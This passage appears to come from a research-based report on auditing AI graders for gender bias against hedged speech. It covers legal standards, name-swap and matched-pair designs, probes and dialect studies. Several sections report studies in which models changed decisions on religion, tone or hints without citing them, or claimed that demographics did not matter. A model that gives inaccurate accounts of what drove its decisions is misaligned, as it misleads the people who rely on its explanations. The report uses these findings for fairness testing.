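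Even if the guidelines were withdrawn, people could still challenge a practice that disproportionately harms one sex, because the Civil Rights Act itself has allowed such challenges since 1991. The challenger must show that a particular practice caused the difference. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the challenger can answer that an equally effective alternative would do less harm.

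The Office of Legal Counsel would make such cases much harder to win, because it presumes that selection procedures are related to the job and would condemn only irrational or arbitrary ones. An employer could probably meet that standard by saying it penalizes hedging because it wants people who sound decisive. Former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long enforced these provisions without finding a constitutional conflict, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law should judge AI screens as it judges any others, by whether they measure what the job requires. She regards the statute as one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for such systems.

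The 80% line is still a convenient way to describe how large a gap is, but employers can't rely on it to predict what federal agencies will do.

### Grading real interviews

The calculation predicts a gap from two averages. A more direct method is to grade real answers from women and men, with their gender hidden, and compare the marks. No published study appears to have done this for interviews. The experiment with AI code reviewers compared real work by women and men, but code contains few hedges.

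*Invisible Filters* comes closest, although it mainly compares countries. Rao and colleagues had their 200 job seekers, half in India and half in the UK or Ireland, record video answers to five questions for an unspecified professional job. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Technical problems reduced the set to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

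GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table gives GPT-4o's median ratings, followed by the UK advantage that remained after the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability, hedges and assertive words.

| Quality | India | UK | UK advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 | 0.49 |
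| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.83 |

All four differences in GPT-4o's ratings were statistically significant. Gemini also rated the UK transcripts higher, except on self-promotion. Rao and colleagues suspect a bias toward Western ways of speaking, but the UK answers may have been better. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Without independent ratings of the answers, we can't tell how much of the gap is bias.

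Hedging had no significant effect on any of the four ratings, and people who hedged more scored slightly higher. For hireability, the reported statistics imply a correlation of about +0.09 after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.23. The penalty in the pass-rate example corresponds to a correlation of −0.3, far outside that range. Assertive words were also associated with higher ratings, but this fell just short of significance.

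A penalty could still exist but be hidden if thoughtful candidates both hedge more and give better answers. The researchers give "maybe" and "perhaps" as examples of hedges. If their list left out "I think", they missed the kind of hedge with the clearest gender difference in interviews.

Other features had clearer effects. Transcripts with longer sentences got lower ratings on all four qualities, and so did transcripts that were easier to read. These two results are hard to separate because the readability formula includes sentence length. Transcripts with more varied vocabulary got lower ratings for self-promotion and storytelling. The researchers measured variety by dividing the number of different words by the total, a ratio that tends to fall as people talk longer and repeat themselves. They didn't adjust for length, so the models may have rated longer answers higher.

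### Changing only the name

Rao and colleagues then tested whether names alone affected the ratings. They took 50 of the Indian transcripts and made eight versions of each, with names that suggested a woman or a man, North or South India, and an upper or lower caste. GPT-4o rated all 400 versions.

Region and caste had no significant effect. Gender had a small effect on hireability (*p* = 0.031) and positive impression (*p* = 0.034), but not on the other two ratings. The researchers doubt that these effects are real, because follow-up comparisons found no significant difference. Testing four ratings also raises the risk of a false positive, and a standard correction would require a *p*-value below 0.0125. Even so, the researchers oversimplify when they state in their abstract that changing names had no significant effect. With fifty transcripts, the test could have missed a modest effect.

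A larger experiment did find a preference for women's names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) put female and male names on identical résumés in a Japanese setting and compared 2,976 pairs of scores. Across five models, the version with a woman's name scored 0.162 points higher on average. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o, the model Rao and colleagues used in their name test. It was not significant in Llama 3.3, which had the largest hedging penalty in the interview benchmark. If an employer gives its grader applicants' names, a preference like this could offset or outweigh a hedging penalty.

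### Measuring the gap directly

*Invisible Filters* also shows how a comparison of real answers can mislead. Women made up 64 of the 100 UK participants but 42 of the 100 Indian ones. Pooling the two countries would put women ahead on hireability by about 0.1 marks even if gender made no difference, because a larger share of the women were in the UK group, which scored higher. That is five times the gap predicted from hedging, and in the opposite direction. A tester should therefore compare women and men within the same country.

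To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.045 standard deviations in such a comparison, a tester would need about 7,700 women and 7,700 men. The UK group in *Invisible Filters* was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

It would be more efficient to grade every answer twice, once as spoken and once with the hedges removed. The tester would calculate how many marks each person gains from the edit, then compare the average gains of women and men. If women gain 0.05 marks more, hedging accounts for 0.05 marks of whatever gap exists between women's and men's marks. Differences in ability mostly cancel out, as they do with matched pairs. If the gains have a standard deviation of 0.3 marks, compared with 1 for the marks themselves, about 700 women and 700 men would be enough to detect a difference of 0.045 marks. The edited answers need the same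 checks as any matched pair.

The original marks are still worth comparing because they reflect every other difference between women's and men's answers. But a gap between the averages isn't necessarily bias, and equal averages don't prove that the grader is fair, since women could have given better answers and lost marks for their style. To detect that, the tester would need people to rate the content of the same answers with the hedges removed, then check whether the grader gave equal marks to women and men whose content was equally good.

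## Testing whether the grader is reacting to gender

Claims of "unconscious bias" go further than saying that a grader penalizes hedging or that women lose marks as a result. Kharchenko and colleagues describe hedges as "subtle enough to test for unconscious bias", which could mean any of three things in an AI grader:

- Hedges lower the mark, but the grader's written reasons don't mention them. This is an unstated bias.
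- The grader associates hedging with women.
- The grader lowers the mark because of that association.

A hedging penalty alone doesn't establish any of these three claims. A grader that marks down uncertainty in anyone, and gives that as its reason, could produce exactly the same scores. One claim can also be true without the others, so each needs its own test. For example, a grader may cite a "lack of detail" for a mark that hedges caused, yet not associate hedging with women.

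### Comparing stated reasons with measured causes

Matched pairs show how hedges affect the mark, and the tester can compare this effect with the reasons the grader gives. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison a formal test. They count a factor as an unstated bias if changing it significantly shifts a model's decisions and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. The percentage excludes cases where the decision stayed the same because they give no evidence that the factor mattered.

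Suppose a grader gives a pass or fail to the hedged and unhedged versions of 100 answers. In 18 pairs the unhedged version passes and the hedged one fails, and in 4 pairs the reverse happens. If hedging made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The tester then reads the grader's reasons for those 22 pairs. If the grader cites hedging in 5 of them (23%), the bias is unstated, but if it cites hedging in 12 (55%), the penalty is stated fairly openly.

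The tester has to decide in advance which of the grader's reasons count as citing a hedge. "The candidate sounds unsure" clearly counts. "Lacks detail", the most common complaint in the interview benchmark, doesn't, and "poor communication skills" is ambiguous. Arcuschin and colleagues count paraphrases and implicit references, but not passages that only repeat the input. They used a language model to sort the reasons, and its labels matched human judgements on 84 of 100 examples.

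The test covered seven models from 2025, which made yes-or-no decisions about job, loan and university applications. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on a loan when a sentence about the applicant's religion changed, but it never cited religion as a reason. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

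The finding closest to hedging is about tone. Two of the seven models, both versions of Google's Gemma 3, approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, usually without citing the tone. So a model can favor a writing style without stating it, although this preference was for formality rather than hedging, and most of the models didn't show it.

A grader can also mention a factor and deny that it mattered. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' demographics, sometimes calling them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such denials as mentions, so their test can miss a bias that a model denies. The tester should rely on the scores even if a grader writes that it ignored the hedges.

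### How often models report what influenced them

Research on other tasks suggests that models often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

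The result depends on which text the tester reads. Young found acknowledgments, using a keyword search, in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces, the working they produce before answering, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. A tester who can see a grader's reasoning trace should therefore check it as well as the short explanation given with the mark.

A lack of sexist remarks in the grader's reasoning is also weak evidence that its grades are unbiased. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning steps was only moderately correlated (below 0.6) with bias in the output.

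These studies didn't involve grading, and a hint about the answer is more conspicuous than an "I think". The studies give good reason to distrust a grader's explanations, but they don't estimate how often graders fail to mention hedges.

### Testing for an association with women

The simplest way to test whether the model associates hedging with women is to ask it how likely each speaker is to be a woman. The tester shows it one version of an answer at a time, then compares its estimates for the two versions. The model may give low estimates for every answer about databases, but comparing versions of the same answer cancels out the effect of the topic. The tester asks in a separate conversation from the grading so that the question can't influence the mark.

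The model's guesses can reveal an association even if they are wrong. Given the effect size of 0.15 for hedges and equal numbers of women and men, someone who hedges one standard deviation more than average is only about 54% likely to be a woman. A model that raises its estimate from 50% to 80% because of an "I think" has a much stronger stereotype than that effect size supports.

No published study appears to have run this test on hedges. In a related experiment, Janzen and colleagues trained a small language model to predict gender from coding prompts. It was right about 62% of the time on new prompts, compared with 58% for always guessing "man". The model associated words like "thanks" and "please" with women, while "think" was not among the most informative words. Gender is therefore hard to detect in such prompts, but a general-purpose model could still associate hedging with one gender.

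Developers may have trained a model not to guess people's gender, so it might answer "50%" every time. The tester could instead have it write a short story about each candidate, then count how often the stories use "she". The tester could also use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

Van Koevering and Field trained probes on a small Llama model. One probe was 98.8% accurate at distinguishing prompts in a style associated with women from prompts in a style associated with men. Another was 71.7% accurate at identifying whether the sign-off name was a woman's or a man's. In their abstract, they suggest that the model processes style and names through shared mechanisms, but in their detailed analysis they conclude that it represents the two largely separately, even though both are easiest to detect in the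 same layer.

Hedged and unhedged answers use different words, and any competent language model will represent that difference, so the probe's 98.8% score is not evidence that the model associates hedging with gender. A better test would train the probe to tell women's names from men's in unhedged answers, then apply it to answers without names. If the probe classed hedged answers as women's more often than unhedged ones, and neutral filler had no such effect, the model would probably be linking hedges with women.

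### Crossing hedges with names

Even a strong association might not affect the marks. To find out whether gender changes the penalty for hedging, the tester can submit the hedged and unhedged versions of each answer once under a woman's name and once under a man's. The table gives average marks for two invented graders.

| Grader | Name on the answer | Unhedged | Hedged | Hedging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
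| A | Woman's | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A | Man's | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| B | Woman's | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| B | Man's | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

The result of interest is the interaction:

interaction = penalty with a woman's name − penalty with a man's name

The hedging penalty for women minus the penalty for men is zero for grader A and 0.4 for grader B. Varying only the hedges would show an average penalty of 0.5 for both graders, and varying only the names would show both favoring women by 0.1. Only the crossed test, which varies both, shows that grader B takes off more than twice as much when a woman hedges as when a man does. Carli's experiment with recorded speakers used the same design to study human listeners.

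An interaction is good evidence that the grader treats women's hedging differently, but an interaction of zero doesn't rule out a reaction to gender. For example, a grader might give women one mark less than men and use style to guess the gender of anyone unnamed. If it puts the chance that the speaker is a woman at 45% for an unhedged answer and 75% for a hedged one, hedging lowers an unnamed speaker's mark by 1 × (0.75 − 0.45), or 0.3. When a name indicates the speaker's gender, style no longer affects the guess, so hedging doesn't change the mark for men or women and the interaction is zero.

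To detect a grader that uses hedges as a clue to gender, the tester can include versions of the answers with no name. If the penalty for hedging is 0.3 without names and close to zero with them, the grader is probably doing this. Such a grader would also give lower marks to answers with women's names than to those with men's, whether or not the answers contained hedges.

Interactions take a lot of data to detect. If the penalties vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1 mark, and the penalties under the two names vary independently, the number of answers needed is

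answers = 7.84 × 2 × (1 ÷ interaction)²

Detecting an interaction of 0.4 requires 98 answers, each in four versions. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 requires 1,568 answers, twice as many as detecting a simple hedging penalty of that size.

The top of the scale can also create a false interaction between gender and hedging. If women's names raise marks but many unhedged answers already get a 5, the women's unhedged answers can't score any higher, so the penalty for hedging looks smaller for women than it is.

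The test should use several names for each gender, because a single name may also suggest an age, a class or an ethnic group. Labels such as "a male engineer" are a poor substitute for names because, as Kohankhaki and colleagues point out, American texts often omit "male", and unusual wording can affect a score by itself.

### The nearest crossed experiments

No published study appears to have varied both names and hedging in the same test of an AI grader. The interview benchmark varied hedges and "Invisible Filters" varied names, but neither varied both.

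Van Koevering and Field came closest, although they measured GPT-4's writing, not its marks. They took prompts in both styles and added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The table shows two of their measures.

| Average for GPT-4's documents | Women's style, woman's name | Women's style, man's name | Men's style, woman's name | Men's style, man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
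| Reading level of job applications (US school grade) | 13.35 | 13.21 | 13.72 | 13.73 |
| Length of emails (words) | 193 | 210 | 212 | 212 |

The reading level of the job applications depended on style and hardly at all on the name. The emails were noticeably shorter only when both the style and the name suggested a woman, which looks more like a reaction to gender, but neither this interaction nor any other was statistically significant, so chance could explain it. A name in the sign-off may also be too weak a cue to change how a model treats the rest of a prompt. And since the two styles differed in more than hedges, even a clear interaction would not have isolated the effect of hedging.

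Janzen and colleagues also combined names with styles, but they introduced the writer as "Sarah" only in the women's style and "Jack" only in the men's. Because they never used "Jack" with the women's style, the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the style.

### Matched-guise tests of dialect

The best evidence that models can react to a social group through style alone concerns race. In a matched-guise test, listeners hear one person speak in two dialects or languages and rate the two "speakers" without knowing they are the same person. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They took tweets in African American English, paired many of them with versions in standard American English, and measured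 which words the models predicted would follow "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be".

The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "rude", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's top associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". Training with human feedback had improved models' statements about the group without clearly changing their responses to the dialect.

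Hofmann and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the models were marking down nonstandard English in general, as a grader might mark down uncertainty in general. First, the models' associations resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that surveys of Americans had recorded since 1933, especially the oldest ones. Second, in further experiments, neither a general bias against dialects nor one against departures from standard English adequately explained the results.

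There is no equivalent evidence for hedging yet, but a tester could look for it in the same way. If a model predicts that a person who says "I think I would add an index" is "unsure", that reflects only the meaning of the hedge. If it predicts that the person is "emotional", or better suited to nursing than engineering, it is more likely to be applying a stereotype about women. "Friendly" would be ambiguous, because people also hedge to be friendly.

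The comparison with dialect is limited because one "I think" provides far less information about the speaker than dialect does. African American English has many distinctive features, and people can identify its speakers as Black more often than they would by chance. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in response to texts with more of those features.

Later studies confirm that models react to dialect, but their results differ on what happens when the prompt names it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias against African American English was generally larger when models saw both tweets together. In those comparisons, naming the dialect increased the bias in two of the three models. *Large Language Models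 Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt identified people as dialect speakers.

These results conflict with Hofmann's less than they seem to. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, which developers have trained models not to insult, while the later studies named a way of speaking. Using a name like "Emily" is closer to naming a group than to naming a way of speaking. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) similarly found that explicit information about gender produced less bias in feedback on essays than implicit cues did.

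### When models favor women's names

Hiring studies that change only the name have often found that models favor women. Arcuschin and colleagues detected an unstated gender bias in the hiring decisions of five of their seven models, and all five favored women, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. Every unstated gender bias they found in loans and admissions also favored women. They caution that the direction could partly reflect other differences that came with the names, and their hiring task covered only software engineering.

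An audit by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, described in the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, is closer to interview grading. The researchers changed names and pronouns in job candidates' résumés and interview transcripts, then had 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral evaluate them. The models rated women and members of racial minorities slightly higher than white men. The researchers suggest that training meant to reduce bias may have overcorrected. More recent work still uses the method. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) puts different names on identical résumés and asks how qualified the candidate is.

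A model can favor women's names and still penalize a style that is more common among women, because the two effects may be unrelated. Grader A in the earlier table gives women's names an extra 0.1 and takes 0.5 off every hedged answer. A woman who hedges gets 3.5, and a man who gives the same answer without hedging gets 3.9. Someone who audited this grader only by swapping names would conclude that it favors women and miss the hedging penalty.

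The preference for women's names is also evidence against the simplest gender-based explanation of the hedging penalty. If a grader gives women higher marks and treats hedging as a sign that the writer is a woman, it should give hedged answers higher marks too. Explaining a penalty by gender requires assuming that the grader responds favorably to a woman's name but unfavorably to a woman's style, an assumption that a general penalty for uncertainty doesn't need. Hofmann and colleagues found that kind of split for race, so it is possible, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it for hedging.

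### Comparing hedges with intensifiers

Another way to separate gender from uncertainty is to test words that women also use more often than men but that don't express doubt. Intensifiers such as "really" and "so" fit well, since the gender gap in their use is at least as large as the gap for hedges. No published study of AI graders appears to have tried this comparison.

The database engineer might say, "I would *really* recommend an index on the column the query searches, because reading every row is *so* slow." A grader that marks down signs of a female speaker should lower the score for this answer too, while one that marks down uncertainty should not. Adverbs and modal verbs such as "probably" and "might" allow the opposite comparison because they express uncertainty, but men used them more in the interviews behind the benchmark.

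| Words added to the answer | Who used them more | If the grader marks down uncertainty | If the grader marks down signs of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think" | Women | Lower mark | Lower mark |
| "Really", "so" | Women | No change | Lower mark |
| "Probably", "might" | Men, in one set of interviews | Lower mark | No change or higher mark |

The predictions in the last column depend on what the model associates with women, which may differ from how women speak, so the tester should first ask the model to guess the speaker's gender from each version. If "really" doesn't make the model more likely to guess that the speaker is a woman, then the lack of a penalty for "really" isn't evidence that the model is not reacting to gender.

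Intensifiers can also affect marks for other reasons. "So slow" is informal, which might lower marks in a job interview, and "really" can make a recommendation sound more confident, which might raise them. A penalty for intensifiers would therefore be weak evidence on its own that the grader is reacting to gender. The tester could add an informal phrase that the model doesn't associate with either gender and see whether it lowers marks as much. The hedges that men use more avoid this problem, because they express uncertainty just as "I think" does. If "probably" lowers marks as much as "I think" does, and the model associates only "I think" with women, uncertainty is the better explanation for the penalty.
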